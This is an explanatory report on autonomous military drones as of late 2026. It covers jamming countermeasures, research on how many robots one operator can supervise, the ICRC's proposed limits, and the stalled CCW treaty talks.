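The best public evidence that this worked is *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів (аналіз супутникових знімків)*, an analysis of satellite images published on 1 December 2026 by the Ukrainian data journalist Drozdova (2026). She compared two heavily bombed stretches of the front, one near Selydove in 2025 and one on the Huliaipole front in 2026. Russian crews aim mainly at the tree lines where Ukrainian soldiers shelter, so a crater in an open field is probably a miss. An image from June 2025 showed 704 craters. Of these, 285 were outside fields, 1.3 times the 218 or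 so expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On the Huliaipole front, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting its jamming.

Drozdova's team warn that they don't know where each bomb was meant to land. The ratio also depends on the terrain. Near Selydove, it could only have reached 704 ÷ 218, or about 3.2, even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where there is less land outside the fields, and equally accurate bombing can score higher there. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the landscape, though a Ukrainian soldier on that part of the front told Texty.org.ua that the bombs had become much more accurate.

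The finding supports the engineers in the debate about autonomy. People chose the coordinates, and better antennas seem to have helped more bombs reach them despite jamming, with no target recognition on board. The finding is weaker evidence about drones that a pilot steers. An antenna can tell satellite signals from jamming by direction, because satellites are overhead and jammers are on the ground. A pilot's signal often comes from near the horizon, as the jamming does, and a small drone has little room for a large array.

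### Spreading the work

Better links do not reduce the number of robots one person has to watch. One way to reduce the work is to command by group, with the operator selecting several robots and giving them a single order. A play goes further. It is a plan prepared in advance, as in American football, which the operator calls by name and adjusts with a few details, such as "search this square with four drones and keep two in reserve". Software works out the routes, heights and turns. The Pentagon's Orchestrator is meant to work roughly this way. Plays save the most effort in situations their designers foresaw.

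Several operators can also share a fleet, as workers in a call centre share incoming calls. In the earlier example, an operator with 20 robots fell behind about 8 percent of the time. If five such operators each keep to a fixed set of 20, there is roughly a one-in-three chance at any given moment that at least one of them is behind. If the same five operators take robots from a common queue, the team falls behind only when more than ten of the 100 robots need help at once, which happens about 1 percent of the time. However, an operator may have to rescue a robot without having seen how it got into trouble. The advantage also shrinks if one jammer disables many robots together.

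In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 novices control robots in a simulated bomb-disposal exercise, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. They used either six robots that searched buildings for bombs or those six plus eight that swept for mines. Each person in a pair controlled more than 35 percent fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, with 14 robots, people in pairs also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure.

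However, the second person added little to the main task. In that harder version, pairs found 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain to the remaining mines becoming harder to find as the search went on. Pairs did better when one partner concentrated on mines.

They then used a computer simulation to estimate the value of an operator's spare time. A fully occupied operator reaches each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum. An operator with time to spare can step in sooner, and the simulated team did best when its operator kept about half of his or her capacity free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20 percent penalty for having to communicate. The model left out mistakes and any performance lost in switching between robots, and the figure of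 one half depends on its assumptions. If a similar figure holds in practice, armies should give operators fewer robots than the most they can manage. That would require more operators, whom advocates of autonomy say armies lack.

Better displays might let one person keep track of more drones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality headset display that shows a miniature 3D model of the area, with each drone, its route and any warnings marked on it. Six experienced pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

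| Fleet | Awareness of drone status (1 = perfect) | Inspection points per drone | Points for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 drones | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 drones | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 |

As the fleet grew, its total output kept rising, but the pilots knew less about each drone. With 15 drones, they mostly waited for alerts. Output per drone may have fallen partly because there were only 532 points to inspect. One pilot said five drones would be comfortable and ten "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. Two asked for control groups so they could manage all the drones at one building together. Xu and colleagues didn't compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so the results show where six pilots began to lose track, but not how much the new display helped.

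### Automating flight without automating the strike

One objection is that most of these remedies are themselves automation. While a FleetScape pilot flies one drone by hand, the others avoid collisions, return home or hold position by themselves. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, told reporters that the search for an answer to fibre-optic drones "will likely push the battlefield toward autonomous drones", according to the Odessa Journal. But the answers he listed were interceptors, ambushes and attempts to cut the cables, none of which requires a weapon that picks its own targets.

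Supporters of human control can accept most of the objection, because they want a person to decide whether to strike but don't need that person to fly the aircraft.

| Remedy | What software takes over | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Nothing new | The crew |
| Frequency hopping | Choice of channel | The crew |
| Relay drone | Often, keeping the relay in position | The crew of the attack drone |
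| Jam-resistant navigation | Filtering out the jamming | Whoever sets the coordinates |
| Group orders and plays | Routes and division of tasks | The operator, if the order names the target |
| Shared operators | Flying the robots that nobody is attending to | The operators, if waiting robots hold fire |

Automating flight can make human approval easier to protect. A drone that flies itself can send one still picture of the proposed target instead of continuous video. A picture of perhaps 400,000 bits takes 40 seconds to send over a slow link of 10,000 bits per second, but the lower data rate raises the processing gain from 4 to 2,000 in the same 20-million-hertz band. That delay is usually acceptable for a drone that has been flying for half an hour.

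A moving target is harder because a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 550 metres while the picture is on its way, so onboard software has to keep following it. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but the person who chose the truck wouldn't see a civilian who came into view after the drone took the picture.

The distinction between flying and striking is weakest for plays. As with the order about Line Bravo, an operator who tells six drones to "stop the vehicles on this road" lets the software decide which vehicles to hit. To keep that choice with a person, designers have to make the play pause and show its proposed targets before any drone attacks, which uses up some of the time the play saved.

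## The case for limiting autonomy by law and policy

Campaigners for a treaty mostly accept that jamming, large fleets and competition push armies towards autonomous weapons, but they deny that this pressure justifies the weapons. Armies found poison gas useful enough to use on a huge scale in the First World War, and nearly every state has since agreed to give it up.

The most detailed proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law (the laws of war). "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons," according to its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only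 things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles, and only where there are no civilians. Their use would also be limited in area, duration and scale. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene, or, where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does. The definition covers landmines, which also strike without a person selecting the victim. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target somebody has already defined, so most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance fall outside it. It also excludes software that recommends targets to people, although CSIS thinks decisions to strike are moving into such software.

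### Distinguishing civilians and judging proportionality

The law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants and military objects, but not civilians or enemies who are wounded or surrendering. ICRC worries mainly about timing, because someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. That person therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. ICRC thinks this is possible only if the targets' legal status is unlikely to change in the meantime.

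A tank usually passes this test, but a civilian bus that the army has borrowed to move troops doesn't, because it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the drone finds it. People are the hardest case, since a wound or a decision to give up can turn a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. A sensor may have trouble telling a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to raise it. Armies also disagree on what counts as surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

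The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both change with time and place. Destroying a truck may matter a great deal during an assault and hardly at all the next morning. A drone's software might count the bystanders, but it can't account for the truck's value to the commander's plan unless somebody keeps supplying that information.

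Limits on area and duration reduce the danger even if the software gets no better. Suppose that 12 civilian trucks an hour cross the area a group of drones is searching, and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for military ones. In half an hour the expected number of mistakes is

12 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06.

If the same drones search an area four times as large for six hours, and traffic grows in proportion, it is

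12 × 4 × 6 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9.

The ICRC goes further and says that only people can reliably judge the context of an act such as surrender. This is partly a prediction about technology, which better AI could prove wrong. But the ICRC also argues that some legal duties require human judgement, however accurate the machine is, because the laws of war place them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This argument will not convince someone who thinks that only results matter under the law.

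### Responsibility for unlawful deaths

Human Rights Watch has warned that AI weapons leave gaps in accountability (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a drone kills a family because of an unforeseen error, probably neither the commander who launched it nor the programmers had criminal intent.

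The ICRC insists that the people who plan, order or carry out an attack remain accountable and cannot delegate their legal judgements to a machine. Even so, a court might be unable to convict anyone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, so it hunts for them one by one. If the swarm then breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible.

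Courts seldom convict the crew of a piloted drone for an honest mistake, so a gap in accountability already exists. Autonomy probably widens it, because fewer people know enough about each strike to be at fault. States could narrow it by holding the commander responsible for everything the weapon does after activation. Some commanders would then refuse to launch the weapon, and many supporters of a treaty limiting autonomy would welcome that.

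### The dignity of those targeted

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". An ICRC expert said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). On this view, a human should at least consider each person and decide whether to kill them. Killing people because they match a profile is wrong even if the profile is accurate and all of them are lawful targets.

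The usual objection is that soldiers already kill people this way. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the individuals in the trench, but it does know that it is attacking that trench now, and it can decide not to. Testing the software cannot settle whether that difference matters morally. The argument applies only to weapons aimed at people or at vehicles with people inside, not to guns that shoot down missiles.

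### Escalation

The ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict and may interact in unforeseen ways with other weapons, including the enemy's. If two rivals' armed drones were patrolling the same strait, one drone's software could classify a close pass as an attack and fire, and the other side's drones could fire back before anyone ashore knew what had happened. Human crews react more slowly, which gives them time to ask for orders. If all the drones on one side run the same software, they may also make the same mistake at once.

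This danger is still hypothetical, and uncrewed vehicles can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate. Restraint might have been much harder if a crew had died. But Trump had time to think before deciding, and a weapon that returns fire by itself would remove that time.

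### Replies from opponents of a ban

Russia contends that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, and thinks it already forbids a weapon so opaque that using it amounts to firing blind. The dispute is over whether to add fixed prohibitions. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out some attacks that might be lawful today, such as one on an occupied trench in an empty desert. Supporters of the ban accept this because a simple rule is easier to teach, design for and enforce than case-by-case judgement.

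Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation, objected to focusing narrowly on the final decision to fire. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he drew on American operations in which troops killed civilians even though a person had made that decision. He argued that human control should cover the whole targeting process, including intelligence and planning. This is a good reason not to treat a person at the trigger as sufficient protection, especially if that person approves targets by habit, but a weaker reason to remove the person, who may still catch an error that the planners missed.

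Other opponents of limits say that machines could spare civilians by being more accurate and never acting in fear or anger. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is limited evidence, since nobody knows how the same armies would have fought with cruder weapons, but it does suggest that accuracy helps civilians only when the people choosing the targets want to spare them.

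### The rules in December 2026

The main American limit is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The deadline for updating it was 3 September 2026, so details of the 2023 version may have changed. That version doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and room for "appropriate" human judgment. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an urgent case.

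"Appropriate" has no agreed meaning. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has never said so directly. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, since it is the department's own policy.

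A supplier can set limits too, but only on its own product. When Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had other AI companies to turn to.

Most governments want more than this. The ICRC reports that in 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, and that later that year 164 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors that stressed the urgency of the problem. The Assembly passed another resolution in 2024, but neither resolution is binding.

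Negotiators have worked mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. By the summer of 2026 its expert group had a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and would set detailed requirements for human control and testing. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but objected that it didn't ban targeting people and had lost an earlier clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. In September the group adopted a version that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down.

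The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate the protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still had states agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

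The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni may be right that consensus allowed nothing better, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028.

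Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty, which must include some outside the CCW. At the conference, the coalition counted 98 states, which JURIST describes as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. These states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

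Washington and Beijing have made a much vaguer commitment. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). No written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

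One small drone attacking one truck is hardly a major military action, and a commander who launches a swarm is in some sense involved in everything it does. Unless the two governments define these words, the agreement would allow nearly every weapon that the treaty campaigners want to ban.

### Whether autonomy is inevitable

People who call autonomy inevitable often conflate two predictions. One is that robots will do more by themselves, which is already happening. The other is that no limit on which targets weapons may attack will survive, though some such limits have lasted and others have not.

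Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars without an operator since the early 1990s. Yet the ICRC reports that armies still typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and nearly always under supervision. Users may also choose not to use all of a drone's autonomy. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

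Most of that restraint dates from before the mass jamming in Ukraine, and it may be weakening. Since February 2025 Russia has used a drone called the V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no radio link.

Past treaties also give mixed evidence on whether limits on weapons work. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely, and the ICRC cites this as proof that early rules can work. But armies had other ways to do what those lasers did, which made the lasers easy to give up. Mines are a closer comparison because many soldiers thought they needed them. Most of the world's states joined the mine ban, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or Belarus, gave notice that they would leave it.

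Compliance is harder to verify for autonomous weapons than for mines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a technician can change the software after the inspector leaves. In 2021 a UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya pursuing retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

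Some limits would be easier to check than others. The battery caps how long and how far a small drone can search. Engineers can examine captured drones to see whether the software contains a target profile for people, and can cut the control signal to see what the drone does. Repeated strikes on civilians would leave evidence on the ground. Outsiders would have almost no way to tell whether a person approved a particular strike. The drone's control station could log every approval, but the army that owned the log would decide who saw it.

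A state could therefore accept the ICRC's rules and still suspect its enemy of cheating. How much it would lose by complying depends on what the rules would stop its drones from doing when jamming cut the link to their operators.

| What the drone does after losing its link | Would ICRC's proposed rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Flies home or continues along its route | Yes, because navigation alone falls outside them |
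| Finishes an attack on a truck the pilot has already chosen | Yes, though the ordinary laws of war still apply |
| Finds and attacks a tank where there are no civilians | Unclear: the target and place qualify, but nobody can intervene, so the drone might have to disable itself |
| Finds and attacks a tank in an inhabited town | No |
| Finds and attacks a pickup truck of a kind that soldiers use | No |
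| Finds and attacks a soldier | No |

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them, 45 after the pilot has chosen a target. Terminal guidance would let those 45 continue to their targets. Rules requiring a human to choose each target would therefore prevent at most 15 attacks, and fewer if the army used fibre-optic cable or got close enough to choose targets before the signal faded.

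Barring drones from hunting soldiers on foot or in ordinary vehicles on their own would especially hamper an outnumbered army that has to stop infantry. It would matter less for long-range drones attacking fuel depots or airfields, because planners can choose those targets before launch and the drone only has to reach the right place.

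## How many robots one person can supervise

A rule that a person must choose each target puts an army at little disadvantage if one operator can supervise 100 drones, but at a large one if the limit is six. There is evidence for both figures. They differ mostly because of how often the robots need help and whether the operator deals with them one by one or in groups.

### The basic formula

The simplest formula for this limit, the fan-out (FO), comes from Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004):

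FO = AT ÷ IT.

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot. If a robot works for five minutes after each command and the operator needs one minute to give the next, one operator can keep five robots working.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The operator looks over all the robots and picks the one that most needs help, recalls what it was doing, decides what it should do next, and enters the command. With several robots, entering the command takes little of this time, so voice control saves less time than software that plans routes. The first two parts tend to take longer as the fleet grows, because there are more robots to check and more situations to remember.

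A second version of the formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can be ignored before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Suppose an operator spends IT on one robot and then leaves it alone for NT. In that time the operator can help NT ÷ IT other robots. Counting the first robot as well,

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1.

The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, because its activity time is then NT + IT. A car, for example, keeps moving while the driver steers, but its neglect time is close to zero, so one person can drive only one. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time is NT alone. The first version then gives a result that is lower by one than the second, because it counts only the robots that are working.

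Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone and timing them. The results were too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to cope. Soldiers who distrust their robots will presumably step in early too, however capable the software is.

The researchers then held races in which eight people at a time competed for prize money by searching mazes with simulated robots. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number in motion.

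| Type of robot | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better software more than tripled the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, in the denser maze. With the same planning robots, fan-out rose from 5.1 to 9.1 when there were fewer obstacles and fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when the display forced people to scroll. Fan-out therefore depends on the task and interface as well as the robot, and in war the enemy also tries to make the task harder.

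A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because the robots reached their next obstacle sooner. Yet the robots one person could supervise covered about 80 percent more total distance in a given time (5 × 1.62 ÷ 4.44 ≈ 1.8). So a commander might reasonably prefer two fast drones to four slow ones.

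### Robots that wait for help

Both versions describe an ideal operator, who notices every problem at once and never has two robots in trouble together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), which is how long a robot in need of help waits because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

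If each robot can work alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help, one person can run 600 ÷ 60 + 1 = 11 robots, as long as none has to wait for help. If each robot also waits 60 seconds for help, the number falls to 600 ÷ (60 + 60) + 1 = 6.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait time | Robots per operator | Operators for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s | 60 s | 0 s | 11 | 91 |
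| 600 s | 60 s | 60 s | 6 | 167 |
| 11,880 s (3.3 hours) | 60 s | 60 s | 100 | 10 |

For one person to run 100 robots with one-minute waits, each robot must work alone for 3.3 hours at a time. This is more realistic than it sounds for drones that fly for half an hour, since only about one flight in seven would need help if problems arise at random.

But if a person has to approve every strike, each attack drone needs attention at least once per flight. Neglect time then can't exceed the flight time, however good the software is. With half-hour flights and one minute per approval, the limit is 1,800 ÷ 60 + 1 = 31 drones, or 16 if each approval also involves a one-minute wait. Quicker approvals would raise the limit but leave less time to check the target. One approval could also cover several drones attacking the same target.

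Waits get longer as the fleet grows. If the times in the example are averages and the robots run into trouble at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 38 seconds with six robots and 129 seconds with 11, even if the operator notices every problem immediately. An operator running 11 robots, the ideal limit, would also have to work without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of the ideal limit would allow seven robots, and the one-half that Whetten and colleagues arrived at in their simulation would allow five.

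The formula treats all waiting as time the operator has lost. That is fair when an idle operator has missed a problem, but harder to defend when robots queue, because the operator is busy helping another robot and the formula already counts that time.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones waited mostly because their operators had not noticed problems. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones on real missions. Each person had to change the plan seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another, as threats and targets moved.

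Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule in a table, and the second drew it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, problems that nobody noticed went unattended for 264 seconds. Robots waited 35 seconds in a queue and another 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the relative lengths of these delays matter more than the exact times. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target. Others let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it.

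When Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others. The software that suggested changes backfired in the busier session, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped watching the drones. Only three people used each version, so one inattentive person could have shifted a result considerably. Everyone had four drones, so the researchers calculated the effect on larger fleets rather than observing it. They present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

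Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gave 12 people two, four, six or eight simulated robots and eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick anything up, the person had to find a city on a map, a task meant to imitate checking a camera image. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots. With six or eight, people also left more robots behind when time ran out, so the best team size was between four and six.

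None of the formulas predicted that range consistently. The one that left out waiting gave low answers when Crandall and Cummings used measurements from small teams and higher answers with measurements from large teams. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which made neglect time look short, while people with eight left the robots alone until they arrived. The formula that included waiting gave steadier answers, but they were too low. An army therefore can't work out how many operators it needs for hundreds of robots by timing a few in a test.

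### One commander and 100 robots

The best-documented case that one person can supervise many more robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which teams developed robot swarms for operations in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on data from the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

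The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of a training town with the drones and ground robots marked on it. The commander mostly dealt with groups of robots, launching the team's prepared plan in phases and then giving further orders, such as surveying a particular building. Software usually picked suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes and could replace one another when batteries ran low.

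Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent, although the paper gives 3.2) were in the overload range. The abstract says that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which is also defensible because the overload came in bursts and eight of the 12 shifts had at least some. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16.2 percent of estimates were in the overload range.

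The size of the swarm explains little of the overload. The shift with the largest share of overload, 9.5 percent, involved only 26 simulated robots. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the wireless network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders through a faulty system. Another time, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander recalled. An enemy could deliberately create the same conditions by jamming.

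The figure of 100 also needs explanation. On the main days of the exercise, a single commander had between 81 and 93 physical robots, along with simulated ones. The team fielded 140 physical robots on the last day, but two commanders shared them. The robots were not all active at once, because drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies quickly put many robots out of action. During the demonstration for visitors, 74 of the 91 robots that were ready set off, many of them more than once.

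There were only two commanders, and both had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the server and relayed messages. A newly trained soldier with less support might manage far fewer robots.

The exercise also left out much of the hardest work. Printed square codes stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a code could look up what it had found, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was holding a rifle or a spade. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network had too little capacity. The designers assumed that the commander would have a fast, reliable data link to the battlefield, although the real network often failed.

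The headset also had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This is a serious weakness because watching the swarm was a large part of the job. The trial is still good evidence that one expert can direct nearly 100 physical robots that find their own way and accept group orders, though it is very weak evidence that one person can judge what 100 robots have found.

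### Why groups raise the number

Group orders largely explain the difference between the OFFSET result and the laboratory limit of four to six robots. A commander who can manage six groups of 16 drones can direct 96 drones. The commander's work then depends on the number of groups, as long as the drones in each group can resolve problems without the commander's help.

Individual problems quickly use up that advantage. Suppose each of the 96 drones needs one minute of personal attention every two hours. The operator is then busy for

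96 × 60 ÷ 7,200 = 80 percent

of the time, before giving a single group order. One OFFSET commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots and the commander had to select them one at a time. In one such case, picking a physical drone instead of a simulated one could have endangered people standing near the launch area.

Groups also change size as drones crash, run out of power or join the mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

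When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report more effort than when it had stayed at the smaller size. When it grew by two, they tended to report the same effort or less. Hunt and colleagues think people carry over some strain from a harder clip and ease into a slightly larger swarm. The effort pattern was gone by the time the change reached eight drones, but with changes that large, accuracy fell when the swarm grew and rose when it shrank.

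If the effect holds in the field, an operator who is slowly losing drones may feel little relief from having fewer to watch. But the participants only watched short clips and gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most such monitoring, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Ratios in demonstrations and in combat

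The largest ratios announced in 2026 come from Chinese state television. On 20 January, CCTV reported on a test by the National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society (2026). DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cautioned that controlling a swarm from one screen typically means supervising it as a mission commander.

On 25 March the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, with one person apparently controlling a fleet of drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) puts the fleet at 96 drones and names the developer as the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. The organisers had placed three similar-looking targets in a strike zone, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. That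 is a harder test than a single obvious target, but much easier than a town with an unknown number of targets.

The company's engineers also said the drones could complete the mission together "even with zero signal". If that is true, nobody is supervising the 96 drones when they have no signal.

Published British ratios are much smaller. In a 2025 trial on Salisbury Plain, one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles, Forces News reported. Australian, British and American soldiers tested swarms there again in June 2026. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) described software that divided a search area among the drones, but didn't say how many drones each operator controlled.

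The number of drones per operator is also small in combat. *Stronger together*, an article on Ukrainian swarm software, describes the first reported success of a system from the company Swarmer, in which one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. Another system, Pasika, lets drones fly to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A Ukrainian operator said it worked well against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for drones sent one at a time. Because the drones are already overhead, the operator can spend more time on targets.

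| System | Robots per person | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese university test, reported January 2026 | More than 200 | Demonstration on state television |
| Atlas, March 2026 | 96 | Demonstration on state television, with three prepared targets |
| OFFSET, November 2021 | 81 to 93 physical robots, plus simulated ones | Field exercise, with printed codes as targets |
| Salisbury Plain, 2025 | 3 | Army trial |
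| Swarmer in Ukraine | 3 | Combat |

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes current technology as one operator running several platforms. According to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but neither Russia nor Ukraine has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. BAE Systems, which develops swarm software and has an interest in promoting it, wrote in May that swarms were "a long way from being deployed in reality" (*Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms*, 2026). In September David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said both sides were still racing to build them (Hauschild, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, 2026).

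A large number of robots in one battle doesn't mean that each person supervised many of them. In November a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking its positions without infantry, according to Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers*. Each of those robots could have had its own driver.

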